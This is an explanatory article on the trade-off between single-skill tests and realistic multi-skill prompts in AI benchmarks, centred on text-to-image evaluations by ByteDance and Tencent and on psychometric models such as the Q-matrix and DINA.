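# Realistic multi-skill prompts or single-skill tests: a trade-off in AI benchmark design

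## Single-skill tests, realistic prompts and the labels attached to them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test cases used to compare models. Each test case, or item, pairs a task with a rule for scoring the result. Some benchmarks use short items that each depend, as far as possible, on one skill, such as counting. Others use prompts that resemble real requests, and detailed requests usually require several skills. The choice affects what a score means and how much a developer can learn from a failure. Much of the recent debate concerns text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written description, but the same problem arose earlier in tests of language.

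### One prompt, three skills

*MEF* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how the technology company ByteDance evaluates image models, uses the example prompt "three cats and two pillows on a sofa". A model has to draw the right objects, in the right numbers, in the right place. For each image, a grader scores each requirement 1 if the image fully meets it and 0 if not. The grader also gives the image a single overall mark, which is a pass only if everything is right.

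| Image | Objects | Counting | Placement | Single mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cats and two pillows on a sofa | 1 | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| Four cats and two pillows on a sofa | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fail |
| Three cats on a sofa, two pillows on the floor | 1 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| Three cats on a sofa, no pillows | 0 | 0 | 0 | Fail |

A developer who sees only the last column learns that the model got the prompt wrong three times out of four. The middle columns are more useful because they record the extra cat and the misplaced pillows as different errors. Each requirement that a grader scores separately is a *test point*. A single mistake can still lower more than one score. In the bottom row, the model's only mistake was leaving out the pillows, but it got three zeros because a picture without pillows can't show two pillows on the sofa. A designer could tell graders to skip the counting check whenever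 an object is missing, but then the counting scores of different models would be based on different images.

Graders often use a scale from 1 to 5 instead of a pass or fail, which gives credit for a near miss. But they must then decide how much each error matters, such as whether a fourth cat is worse than two pillows on the floor. Dong and colleagues use this example to make the point that the weight of each component often depends on the individual evaluator.

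Image models can score much lower when a whole prompt must be right than when each part is scored separately. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) had people check images from eight models part by part, where a part is an object, a count, an attribute such as a colour, or a relation. The best score was 85.3 percent on parts and 35.8 percent on whole prompts. Most of that gap can be explained by multiplying the chances of getting each part right. The prompts had three to ten parts, and if each part had an independent 85.3 percent chance of success, a six-part prompt would be entirely right about 39 percent of the time (0.853 to the sixth power). A low pass rate on long prompts therefore does not by itself show that the skills interfere with each other.

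### The case for isolating a skill

A single-skill test of counting uses a much simpler prompt. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), the older benchmark that Kamath and colleagues set out to replace, puts a number from two to four and the name of a common object into a fixed phrase, producing prompts like "a photo of three cats". An object-detection program then counts the cats in the generated image. If the number is wrong, the most likely cause is that the model failed at counting. GenEval reports scores for six such categories, which helps developers see which skills need work. For example, *Nucleus-Image* (2026), a report on a new image model, gives an overall score of 0.87, but its category scores include 0.99 for drawing a single object, 0.78 for counting, and 0.71 for giving two objects their own colours.

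Even single-skill tests do not fully isolate one skill. GenEval's program confirms that the object is present before it checks the number, so a model that cannot draw a recognisable cat will fail an item that tests counting cats. Items that test position require the model to draw two objects. "Single-skill" therefore describes the designer's aim, which some items meet more closely than others.

The aim of testing one skill at a time is older than image generators. Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, complained that each question in the reading and science tests of the time needed so many sub-tasks that nobody could clearly identify what a system lacked. They built bAbI, a set of twenty toy tasks that each check one skill. In the counting task, Daniel picks up a football, drops it, then takes some milk and an apple, and the system has to say how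 many objects he is holding. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied a similar idea to language software with CheckList, a method in which testers list linguistic capabilities and write batches of simple cases for each. One commercial program for telling positive from negative opinions failed 76.4 percent of a batch on negation, with sentences such as "I didn't love the food", a weakness that a single accuracy figure would have hidden.

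bAbI soon drew objections. *Evaluating Prerequisite Qualities for Learning End-to-end Dialog Systems* (2016) describes the bAbI tasks as tests of reasoning over "toy language" and criticises them as very small. It also criticises the alternative at the time, which was to train and judge systems on large collections of real conversations, because this makes each model's precise successes and shortcomings hard to assess. The dispute continues ten years later, and developers now often report results from both kinds of test. *Nucleus-Image*, for example, gives scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 long prompts which, as *FiRe* (2026) explains, describe multiple objects with diverse attributes and relationships.

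### Two ways of sorting the same prompts

Designers who want realistic prompts but also want to trace failures to particular skills attach labels to their prompts. A *scenario label* names the kind of real use that a prompt stands for, such as film or functional design. A *capability label* names a skill that the prompt requires. The two kinds of label sort the same prompts in separate ways. For example, the prompt with the cats and pillows could be meant for a furniture catalogue or for the storyboard of an animated film, and its scenario label would change with the use while its capability labels (objects, counting, placement) stayed the same.

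Magic-Bench-377, the prompt set for *MEF*, has both kinds of label, as does *WeGenBench*, a larger and more recent set from the technology company Tencent. Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) divided its 2,000 general image prompts into 16 non-overlapping scenarios, from portraits to interiors, based on what people ask for in practice. They also tagged each prompt by hand with the capabilities it tests, an average of about 2.7. A developer can average the scores by scenario to find the uses in which a model performs poorly, or by capability to look for the skill at fault.

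The second average needs care because a prompt has one scenario but several capabilities. If a grader gives the cats-and-pillows image a single fail, that fail counts towards the averages for objects, counting and placement, even if the only error was a fourth cat. Counting errors would then lower the placement score of a model that places things well. Capability labels are much more informative when graders also score each test point separately.

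Dong and colleagues call their capabilities "objective", meaning that a grader can check the requirement without a judgement of taste. For example, a grader can check whether the sofa holds three cats without deciding whether the picture is attractive. They even count style as objective, presumably because a grader can recognise a watercolour without liking it. Graders can still disagree about objective requirements. When Kamath and colleagues asked three people to judge each image from the simple GenEval prompts, all three agreed 85.1 percent of the time.

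### What a test can get wrong

A model's ability to count, unlike a person's height, cannot be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a theoretical quantity a construct, a term from social science. A benchmark score is evidence about the construct, and the chapter *Unified validity and threats* in a measurement textbook describes two classic ways this evidence can be poor. The test may leave out part of what it should measure, or something other than the target may affect the score. The chapter treats validity as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how badly a benchmark suffers from each fault.

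*External validity* is the extent to which results on a test hold in the use it is meant to represent. Dong and colleagues' main complaint about earlier image benchmarks is that they lack it. They say these benchmarks concentrate on capabilities and ignore the applications people have in mind. The same complaint can be made about language benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks, while 28.5 percent used only tasks that researchers had constructed for the purpose.

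A single-skill test with prompts like "a photo of three cats" doesn't measure whether a model can count while also handling positions, colours and lettering. A longer prompt does, but the way the model draws pillows can then affect its mark for counting. Marks in single-skill tests can also depend on something other than the skill being tested. GenEval's detection program dates from a time when generated images looked different, and it now rejects many correct ones. Kamath and colleagues found that it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4 percent, while human judges gave it 93.1 percent. With expanded versions of the prompts, the human judges' score rose to 96.7 percent, which leaves the benchmark almost no room to separate good models from better ones. *EPIC* (2026) describes a similar check on a different system, in which GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's program had marked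 wrong and judged that 190 of them met the requirements. Bean and colleagues point to a comparable problem in language tests, about a fifth of which require a specific output format, so a model can know the answer and still lose the mark because of its layout.

Whether a prompt requires several skills is also separate from whether it is realistic. Kamath and colleagues combined objects and attributes at random, producing prompts such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo", which requires several skills but which few customers would type. People also make short requests, and more than a tenth of the English general prompts in *WeGenBench* have ten words or fewer. An evaluation can therefore become harder by combining skills without getting closer to real use, and evidence that combined prompts are harder does not yet show that they predict how satisfied users will be.

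### Three sources of blur

A model can score badly on counting in a set of multi-skill prompts for at least three reasons, and a designer would respond to each differently.

The model may count worse when the prompt also demands other things. For example, it might draw three cats correctly when asked only for three cats, but draw four when the prompt also specifies their sizes. Dong and colleagues report such a drop when they combine numbers with size relations, although they show only a handful of example images as support and write in the caption only that the combination "may be related to" the decrease. If the effect is real, the image itself is wrong, and better grading will not remove the error. A designer who cares about real use would want the test to include such errors, since users will encounter them too.

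The judge may also let one quality affect the rating of another. For example, if an image shows the three cats requested but their paws are badly deformed, a grader may lower its score for following the prompt as well as its score for image quality. This is called the *halo effect*. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the idea to work on human raters from 1920 and gives the effect as a reason for having AI judges assess one criterion at a time. How prone AI judges are to it is not settled. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that grade essays, found no credible sign that the models were more prone to it than the more halo-prone of the human raters in a matched comparison, but it leaves the question open. As a precaution, Kamath and colleagues asked their human judges about image quality in a separate question, so that they could record a complaint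 about a malformed cat there instead of in their rating of how well the image followed the prompt.

Both are cases of *cross-dimensional interference*, in which one skill or quality affects the measured score for another, whether through the model's output or through the judging.

Even without interference, a score can fit several explanations. A single fail on the cats-and-pillows prompt could mean bad counting, bad placement or a forgotten pillow. Separate test points narrow the possibilities, but not always to one. A zero for counting might mean that the model drew four cats, or that it drew three in a heap and the detection program merged two of them, an error that Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge in their own scorer. Finer scoring can help distinguish between these explanations, as can other prompts that share some of the same skills. Measurement theorists have formal models of skills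 for working out when this additional information is enough.

Single-skill tests make failures easier to trace, but they may describe behavior that no user will encounter. Realistic multi-skill prompts are closer to what users do, but they make failures somewhat harder to trace. How much each design loses is an empirical question that depends on how much a model's skills suffer in combination, how well judges can separate one quality from another, and whether results from realistic prompts predict real use better.

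## Design reports: image benchmarks that label both scenario and capability

ByteDance and Tencent have each described in detail how they built a set of prompts labeled by both scenario and capability. ByteDance published its Magic Evaluation Framework, with the 377 prompts of Magic-Bench-377, in September 2025. Tencent published WeGenBench, which has 4,000 prompts, in June 2026. Both companies make image models and want to know what to fix in them, so their reports are good evidence of how designers try to combine realism with diagnosis. The reports are weaker evidence of whether this works, because neither company ran a controlled comparison between its prompts and single-skill tests.

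### Writing prompts to fit the labels

Every prompt in Magic-Bench-377 has one scenario label. ByteDance Seed's released prompt file, *MagicBench*, has 95 prompts for aesthetic design (logos, posters, products), 82 for functional design (slides, charts, teaching material), 80 for art, 75 for film, and 45 for entertainment such as memes and stickers.

The capability labels fall into three groups. The percentages below are the shares of prompts that *MEF* gives for each label.

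| Group | What the labels cover | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Things that a single word can name or describe | Style 64%, aesthetic knowledge 35%, relation 12%, action or state 10%, attribute 9%, atmosphere 6%, quantity 4% |
| Element composition | Demands that arise from combining elements | Matching features to several entities 8%, anti-realism 8%, layout and typography 5% |
| Text expression form | Wording that the model has to interpret | Negation 2%, consistency 2%, pronoun reference 1% |

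A prompt for three purple gemstones and a pink one tests feature matching, because the model has to put each colour on the right stones. A prompt for a ceramic cup floating in the air tests anti-realism. A prompt such as "the bear lies on the ground, the cub lies beside it" tests pronoun reference, because the model has to work out what "it" means.

According to *MEF*, each prompt has between one and four capability labels. But in the file ByteDance Seed released, the prompt "A busy South American market" has none, and a prompt for a two-panel meme of a man refusing something and then approving has six. Some of the published shares don't match the file either. Going by its published share, the "action or state" label should apply to about 38 prompts, but it appears on more than 40 of the first 100.

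ByteDance chose the labels and decided how many prompts each should have before any prompts were written. It balanced what users often ask for, what the company considered valuable and what was difficult for current models. It then recruited professional designers, AI enthusiasts who knew the image tools well, and experienced annotators. It trained them and gave each group prompts that suited its background. For each prompt, a writer started with a scenario and a set of capabilities, chose visual elements to match, and combined them into one request. Reviewers checked and revised the prompts.

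The main rule for joining elements was that a user might reasonably ask for the combination. To test negation, Dong and colleagues prefer "there are no scallions in the noodles" to "there is no elephant in the room". The noodle prompt is more realistic, since people do order noodles without scallions, and it probably also tests negation better. Scallions are a common topping, so a model that ignores the word "no" is likely to add them. A model could pass the elephant prompt by ignoring the whole phrase about the elephant and drawing an ordinary room. Other negation prompts in the set similarly ask for a burger without cheese, a church without a cross and a living room without a coffee table.

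The writers also had to describe things that a grader can see. *MEF* criticises a prompt for a winged creature "as if guarding a lush green mountain", since nobody can tell from a picture whether it is guarding anything. The released set has a similar creature without the mountain. Another rule excludes celebrities, copyrighted characters and regional themes, so that no model benefits from having seen more of one culture. The writers applied this rule loosely, and the set includes Einstein looking at Hawking, zombies from the game *Plants vs. Zombies*, and a family admiring the moon at the Mid-Autumn Festival. Real users often ask for such things, so strict enforcement would have made the comparison between models fairer but the prompts less realistic.

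ByteDance drew on interviews with users and experts, but contributors wrote the prompts to fit a plan. The prompts' realism therefore depends on how well the contributors judged what people ask for.

### Three measurements of the same images

Each model drew four images for every prompt, and people judged the images in three ways.

The first is a preference test in which a person sees two images for the same prompt, without knowing which models drew them, and chooses the left one, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". ByteDance turns the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess, using the Bradley-Terry model. This gives each image model a strength ξ and sets the probability that model A beats model B at 1/(1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)). Fewer than 20 trained experts produced 62,736 valid comparisons, and a public group of more than a thousand people produced 106,287.

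The second is a set of ratings from 1 to 5, by the same experts, on three scoring dimensions. *Prompt following* is how well the image matches the request. *Structural accuracy* is whether bodies and objects are complete and physically plausible. *Aesthetic quality* covers style, colour, composition and light.

The third is the yes-or-no score for each test point, for which evaluators ignore the image's structure and beauty.

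The results for OpenAI's GPT-4o, ByteDance's own Seedream 3.0 and Midjourney V6.1 show what each measurement adds, even though newer models have overtaken all three.

| Measurement | GPT-4o | Seedream 3.0 | Midjourney V6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert preference (Elo) | 1,205 | 1,178 | 1,000 |
| Public preference (Elo) | 1,067 | 1,084 | 989 |
| Prompt following (1–5) | 4.52 | 4.23 | 3.36 |
| Structural accuracy (1–5) | 4.23 | 3.87 | 3.31 |
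| Aesthetic quality (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| Counting (0–1) | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Feature matching (0–1) | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Negation (0–1) | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Pronoun reference (0–1) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

In the experts' preference ratings, GPT-4o leads Seedream by 27 points and Midjourney by 205. On the usual Elo scale, it would therefore win about 54 percent of its comparisons with Seedream and about 76 percent with Midjourney. The ratings don't explain these leads, but the 1–5 scores partly do. GPT-4o follows prompts best and makes the fewest structural errors, while Midjourney draws attractive pictures that often don't match the request.

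The test-point scores are the most useful to a developer. Seedream's 4.23 for prompt following looks good, but the model met only 28 percent of the negation requirements, the worst result of the six models that ByteDance scored this way. Few prompts contain a negation, so the failure hardly affects the average. GPT-4o, the overall winner, has its lowest test-point score in counting, where Ideogram 3.0 scores higher, at 0.74.

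ByteDance also calculates a margin of error for the 1–5 ratings. For *n* prompts with *k* images each, the variance of a model's mean score is (1/(n²k)) × Σ var(aᵢ), where var(aᵢ) is the variance among the scores for prompt *i*. The formula includes only differences between images of the same prompt. Dong and colleagues justify this by noting that a hand-picked set of prompts is not a random sample. But the margin then shows only how much a score would change if the model generated images for the same 377 prompts again. How much it would change with 377 other prompts for the same kinds of use matters more for external validity. As a rule of thumb, the company treats a gap of more than 0.1 between two models as significant, so by that standard Seedream and Midjourney are level on aesthetics.

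### Which qualities people reward

ByteDance has both preferences and ratings, so it can estimate how much each dimension contributes to a win. It fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome, to the individual comparisons. The table shows how far an image's chance of winning rises above 50 percent, in percentage points, when its score on one dimension rises by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary).

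| Who judged, and what | Prompt following | Structural accuracy | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| General users, all prompts | 12.5 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Designers, all prompts | 26.0 | 10.0 | 22.1 |
| Experts, all prompts | 37.7 | 14.2 | 10.9 |
| Experts, art | 32.7 | 12.5 | 10.4 |
| Experts, entertainment | 35.8 | 15.1 | 10.9 |
| Experts, aesthetic design | 38.6 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| Experts, functional design | 38.5 | 18.6 | 9.4 |
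| Experts, film | 40.6 | 11.3 | 8.7 |

Prompt following matters most to every group. If two images are otherwise equal, general users prefer the one that is a standard deviation better at following the prompt 62.5 percent of the time, and experts prefer it 87.7 percent of the time. Designers care about beauty almost as much as accuracy. General users barely react to structural accuracy, though badly malformed limbs still put them off. *MEF* attributes their weak reaction to most models already scoring above 3 and to people overlooking a slightly odd hand.

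The experts' figures need some caution because the same panel supplied both the ratings and the preferences, and it was instructed to prefer an image that was better on one dimension and no worse on the others. A strong link between ratings and preferences is partly a result of that instruction. General users did not give 1–5 ratings, so their lower figures could mean that they care less about these qualities, vote more casually, or disagree with the experts about which images have them.

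The unit of measurement also matters. Across the six models, average scores range from 3.36 to 4.52 for prompt following but only from 3.07 to 3.39 for aesthetic quality. If individual images differ in the same way, a standard deviation is a much smaller step on the 1–5 scale for aesthetic quality than for prompt following, so a full point of aesthetic quality may count for more than it appears to in the table.

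The scenario labels show that Midjourney, which experts rank 16th overall, ranks 9th in art. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the lower weight that experts give to prompt following in art, which lets striking images make up for inaccuracy. But there is a simpler explanation: Midjourney may rank higher mainly because it does better on art prompts, whatever weight the experts apply. In the paper's ratings, it gets its best scores on all three dimensions in art, and it trails GPT-4o in prompt following by 0.84 points there, compared with 1.47 in film. A developer who wants to improve the model for film would need to know which explanation is right, and the labels alone aren't enough to determine that.

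### Keeping one rating from affecting another

Some images are hard to score on each dimension separately. The Chinese word for orca combines the characters for tiger and whale, and one model responded to it with a tiger with a whale's mouth. A grader could mark this down for prompt following, because it isn't an orca, for structural accuracy, because no such animal exists, or for both.

Under ByteDance's written criteria, graders judge each dimension separately. When they rate prompt following, they may deduct for a structural error only if it is severe enough to change what the image depicts. The criteria come with example images, and everyone on the panel trains with them. Candidates must then pass a test by agreeing with the existing experts at least 85 percent of the time. During the work, 5 percent of the items are anchors, pairs in which one image is so clearly better that a careful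 judge should always choose it. Specialists recheck a quarter of the judgements, and ByteDance suspends experts who fall short. For the public votes, it discards people who answer implausibly fast or press the same button dozens of times. This filtering narrowed the margins of error on the Elo ratings by 30 percent.

Anchors and speed checks catch judges who aren't paying attention, and the agreement test catches judges who differ from the rest of the panel. The agreement test would miss a halo effect that the whole panel shares. Only the written criteria and the training directly address cross-dimensional interference.

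To check that they worked, *MEF* reports how strongly each expert's ratings on one dimension correlate with those on another. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For the four experts shown, the figures are:

| Pair of dimensions | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Prompt following and aesthetic quality | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Prompt following and structural accuracy | 0.12 to 0.17 |
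| Structural accuracy and aesthetic quality | 0.26 to 0.28 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are "nearly decoupled". They attribute the higher figures in the last row to images whose structural failures are so severe that the images also look worse.

Low correlations suggest, but don't prove, that the experts judged each quality independently. The correlation between ratings also depends on how the qualities are related in the images themselves. Suppose that accurate images tend to be slightly less beautiful, with a true correlation of −0.2, and that a halo effect adds the same random amount to both of a judge's ratings of an image. If the true qualities each have a variance of 1 and the halo has a variance of 0.4, the ratings will correlate at (−0.2 + 0.4)/1.4, or 0.14. That is within ByteDance's range, even though the halo accounts for 29 percent of the variance in each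 rating.

Careless or inconsistent ratings also push correlations towards zero. If half of the variance in each of two ratings is random noise, an observed correlation of 0.28 corresponds to an underlying one of 0.56. Averaging over many images can reveal a relationship that this noise hides. Across the six models' published average scores, prompt following and structural accuracy correlate at 0.99, and both put the models in the same order. Better models may be better at both, but on a leaderboard, which compares whole models, the two dimensions add almost no separate information. An experimenter could test whether judges separate them by changing one quality of an image while holding the others fixed, as some studies of scoring have tried to do.

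### Thin evidence for some conclusions

ByteDance's evidence that combining skills hurts counting is three illustrated examples, each asking for a quantity, a size relation and a colour relation together. In each, the model counts better once the size relation is removed. Even if the company had chosen these examples at random, all three would come out this way by chance one time in eight if neither version were harder, ignoring ties. Images also vary greatly between attempts. When ByteDance compared a model with itself using one image per prompt, the probability of a significant difference reached 30 percent, so it settled on four. Removing the size relation also shortens the prompt, so the examples can't separate the effect of combining skills from the effect of length. Other researchers have tested the claim under controlled conditions.

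The perfect score for pronoun reference has a different weakness, which is its small sample of about four prompts (1 percent of 377). If GPT-4o's true success rate on such prompts were 70 percent, it would still get all four right about 24 percent of the time (0.7 to the fourth power). The 95 percent confidence interval for four successes in four attempts runs from 40 to 100 percent. Counting each of the 16 images separately would raise the lower end to 79 percent, but that assumes images of the same prompt succeed or fail independently, when a model that misreads a pronoun once will probably misread it again.

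The true number of prompts appears to be higher than four. At least nine of those that ByteDance Seed released have the pronoun label, including one about a humidifier with a brand name on "its bottom". Seedream's score of 0.68 also rules out four prompts, because no number of successes out of 16 rounds to it. All six models' scores would fit eleven prompts with four images each. With nine prompts, the interval for GPT-4o's score of 1.00 starts at 66 percent, and with eleven it starts at 72 percent. GPT-4o is probably good at pronouns, then, but a model that fails on one prompt in five could also score 1.00.

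Some prompts also lack labels for skills they require. One asks for a square, two triangles and three circles, all with pink outlines. It has labels for consistency and feature matching but none for quantity, so a model could draw four circles without losing a mark for counting.

ByteDance had an interest in the outcome. It chose the capabilities (partly from weaknesses seen in its own earlier evaluations), trained the experts, and entered its own model, Seedream, which came second with the experts and first with the public. The judges didn't know which model had produced which image, and the company published Seedream's very poor result for negation, which suggests good faith. An outside leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis had Seedream and GPT-4o almost level, at 1,166 and 1,164.

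*MEF* treats its agreement with an outside leaderboard, a correlation close to 0.8 over eleven models, as a sign that its 377 prompts represent a wide range of use. Most of that agreement comes from the two top-ranked models. Among the other nine, the published scores correlate with the leaderboard at only 0.28 for the public votes and 0.13 for the experts. Recraft V3, for example, is third on the leaderboard and ninth with ByteDance's experts. Dong and colleagues attribute such differences to the prompts and the judges, which is plausible. If so, the choice of prompts and judges can change the order of models that are close in quality.

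### Tencent's larger set

WeGenBench has ten times as many prompts, which should help with small label groups. Its 4,000 prompts are split equally between general images and images that contain text, and each half is split equally between Chinese and English. To match demand, Liang and colleagues made portraits 19.7 percent of the Chinese general prompts, while no scenario exceeds 11 percent of the English ones. The text half has ten scenarios of its own, such as posters, certificates and user interfaces.

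The two companies also define scenarios differently. ByteDance's five scenarios describe what the user wants the picture for, while most of Tencent's describe what is in it, such as animals, food or vehicles. A few of Tencent's are close to skills, such as "Camera & Composition" and "Materials & Textures". Scenes that defy common sense are a scenario in WeGenBench but a capability in Magic-Bench-377. When a model does badly in a scenario that resembles a skill, the scenario label already identifies the likely weakness, so a separate capability label adds little.

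WeGenBench adds a difficulty level to each general prompt:

| Level | What the prompt involves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | One or two concepts, no modifiers | 6.3% |
| L2 | Three or four concepts, simply described | 12.0% |
| L3 | Five or six concepts with one or two constraints | 24.4% |
| L4 | Seven or more concepts with several constraints | 39.7% |
| L5 | Negation, physical common sense, complex interactions or intricate layouts | 17.6% |

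The first four levels add more of the same kind of content, so a developer can see how performance changes as prompts get fuller. The fifth introduces particular skills, such as negation. A drop in performance from L4 to L5 might therefore mean that the prompts are harder overall or that the model can't handle negation.

Software does most of the scoring. Tencent prepared between 2 and 20 yes-or-no questions for each general prompt, nearly 18,000 in all. A vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, answers them for each image. If an object is missing, every question about its colour, material or position also gets a zero, so one omission can lose several marks, as with the forgotten pillows. A second model, trained on expert reviews, gives a score from 1 to 10 based on the prompt as a whole.

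For aesthetics, Tencent took the opposite approach to ByteDance. A model compares each image with reference images at quality levels from 0 to 5. The final level is the lower of two numbers, the overall quality and a ceiling that depends on structure. An image that would otherwise reach level 4, but whose structure is worse than that of the level-3 reference, gets at most level 2. Liang and colleagues introduced the ceiling because other automatic judges gave high marks to colourful images with distorted limbs. The ceiling stops beauty from masking a structural fault, but it also makes the aesthetic level depend on structure by design. A developer who sees a low level has to check the separate judgement on structure to find out whether the image is ugly or has a structural fault, such as a hand with six fingers.

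### What the tags found

Liang and colleagues say that crossing scenarios with tags lets them pinpoint a model's shortcomings, but they publish no table of scores for combinations of scenario and tag, and most of their detailed findings come from the tags alone. On the 10-point scale, Z-Image-Turbo averages 7.26 overall, 6.51 on prompts with complex actions and 5.79 on those with cultural elements. Qwen-Image has a similar overall score, 7.44, but drops only to 7.11 on complex actions and 7.14 on cultural elements. Z-Image-Turbo's developers would therefore have much more reason to work on cultural knowledge than Qwen-Image's. All the models do worse on prompts with several subjects, complex interactions or exact quantities, and even the best have trouble with negation and counting.

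The closest result to a breakdown by both scenario and capability combines a scenario with a language. On English user interfaces, no model scores above 0.55 on a measure of text accuracy that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing and extra characters. A single average would not show this specific weakness, which a developer could act on.

The tag scores are less specific than ByteDance's test points because Tencent averages the scores of whole prompts, so a wrong colour can lower the score for actions. This overlap may be one reason why GPT-Image-2, the strongest model on both the checklist and the 10-point scale, gets 0.97 on the checklist for actions, spatial relations and matching attributes to objects. The checklist questions have their own types, so Tencent could get a more specific score for counting by averaging only the counting questions, but it doesn't do this in the published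 tag table.

Models score 1.0 to 1.7 points higher on short prompts than they do on average. Liang and colleagues call length and complexity a universal bottleneck, but as with the long prompts in GenEval 2, the difference alone doesn't show that any one skill gets worse.

One of their illustrations shows how a full, realistic description can make an error harder to diagnose. The prompt describes a white tennis ball hitting a racket, and GPT-Image-2 draws a yellow-green one. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to draw tennis balls in their usual colour, which overrides the instruction. But the same prompt includes "yellow felt fibers visible", so the error may instead come from conflicting requirements. A single-skill prompt for a white tennis ball would have separated these explanations.

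### About thirteen tag uses per cell

The table of combinations may be missing because each cell would contain few examples. The English general set has 1,000 prompts with an average of 2.69 tags each, or 2,690 tag uses. Sixteen scenarios and 13 tags make 208 cells, so each cell would average 12.9 tag uses.

Thirteen prompts is a small sample for judging a model's performance in one cell. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of the prompts in a cell, with each prompt scored pass or fail. With 13 prompts, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/13), or about 11 percentage points, and the 95 percent margin is roughly 22 points either way. Checklist scores vary somewhat less because they give partial credit, but many cells will have fewer than 13 prompts. In a grid of 208 cells, about ten would look unusual at the 5 percent level by chance, even if the model were equally good at everything.

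Errors by the automatic judge add to the problem. When people compared pairs of images for aesthetic quality, Tencent's method agreed with them on 61 percent of the pairs for which it named a winner, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. It did much better at ranking whole models, where its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the human one, because many of its errors cancel out over 2,000 prompts. The errors may not cancel out over only 13 prompts.

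Tencent set a minimum number of prompts for each scenario but not for each cell (a pairing of scenario and capability), so the scenario averages are more reliable than the cell scores. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points in every cell would take about 246 uses per cell, or some 19,000 English prompts at the current tagging rate. Magic-Bench-377 is even further from having enough prompts per cell. Of the nine identifiable pronoun prompts in its file, three are in functional design, three are in film, and one is in each of the other scenarios.

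Dong and colleagues at ByteDance acknowledge that 377 prompts cover rare uses and complex combinations poorly, and say that in their own work they add dedicated test sets for these, some scored by people and some by software. They use the realistic prompts to compare models on typical requests, and the dedicated sets to examine cases that seldom appear in those requests.

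## Measurement theory: what a score on a multi-skill prompt can reveal

Educational researchers were studying the problem behind ByteDance's dedicated test sets long before image generators existed. A pupil who gets a fraction problem wrong may not know how to find a common denominator, or may not know how to subtract at all, but the mark is zero either way. Statisticians have since worked out which sets of questions let an examiner tell such pupils apart, and which can't do so no matter how many pupils take the test. Much of this work also applies to AI benchmarks.

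### Capability labels as a table

A *Q-matrix* is a table of items against skills, with a 1 where an item requires a skill and a 0 where it doesn't. The psychometrician Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced it in 1983. Any benchmark with capability labels already has one, since each prompt is a row and each label a column. Here is a small example:

| Prompt | Counting | Placement | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
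| Three cats | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A cat on a sofa | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A black cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three cats on a sofa | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three black cats | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A black cat on a sofa | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All six prompts also require the ability to draw a cat. The table can omit this ability as long as every image model in the comparison has it.

The Q-matrix lists which skills an item needs, but not how they combine. For that, an analyst has to choose a statistical model.

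### When every skill is necessary

The best-known choice is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". It treats each skill as present or absent, so α_k is 1 if the test-taker has skill *k* and 0 otherwise. For each item, η is the product of the α values for the skills the item requires, so it equals 1 only if the test-taker has all those skills.

Two kinds of luck then enter. A test-taker with every required skill still fails with probability *s*, the *slip*. One who lacks a required skill still passes with probability *g*, the *guess*. An image model "guesses" in this sense when it can't count reliably but happens to draw three cats. The formula is:

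P(pass) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η)

Suppose the prompt "three cats on a sofa" has a slip of 0.1 and a guess of 0.2. An image model that can both count and place objects passes 90 percent of the time, and a model that lacks one or both skills passes 20 percent of the time. A pass is therefore evidence that the model has both skills, but a fail suggests only that it lacks at least one of them. Zhang, DeCarlo and Ying (2013) point this out in *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification*.

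### When one skill can offset another

A *compensatory* model lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another:

P(pass) = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b), where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are levels of skill on a continuous scale, the weights a₁ and a₂ are how heavily the item draws on each skill, and b is the item's difficulty. If both weights are 1 and b is 1, an image model with skill levels of 2 and 0 passes 73 percent of the time. Models with levels of 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, pass equally often.

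The scoring rule partly determines which measurement model is more realistic. If a single error fails the whole image, excellent placement can't make up for a wrong count, so DINA's "and" is a reasonable description. An overall rating from 1 to 10 is more compensatory, because a grader may forgive a fourth cat in an otherwise excellent picture. Some tasks allow compensation under any scoring rule. For example, a language model that misreads a passage may still answer a question about it correctly from general knowledge.

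### Two image models that both score 0.54

Most image models neither have a skill completely nor lack it completely, so it's often more natural to give each skill a success rate. Suppose that model A gets the number right 90 percent of the time and the position right 60 percent of the time, while model B does the reverse. If success at one is independent of success at the other, the rates multiply:

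| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Placement only | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Counting and placement, single mark | 0.54 | 0.54 |

More combined prompts would measure the 0.54 more precisely but would never separate the two models, whereas a few prompts that test only counting would. With 25 such prompts and one image for each, the expected gap of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.11, which falls to about 0.06 with 100 prompts.

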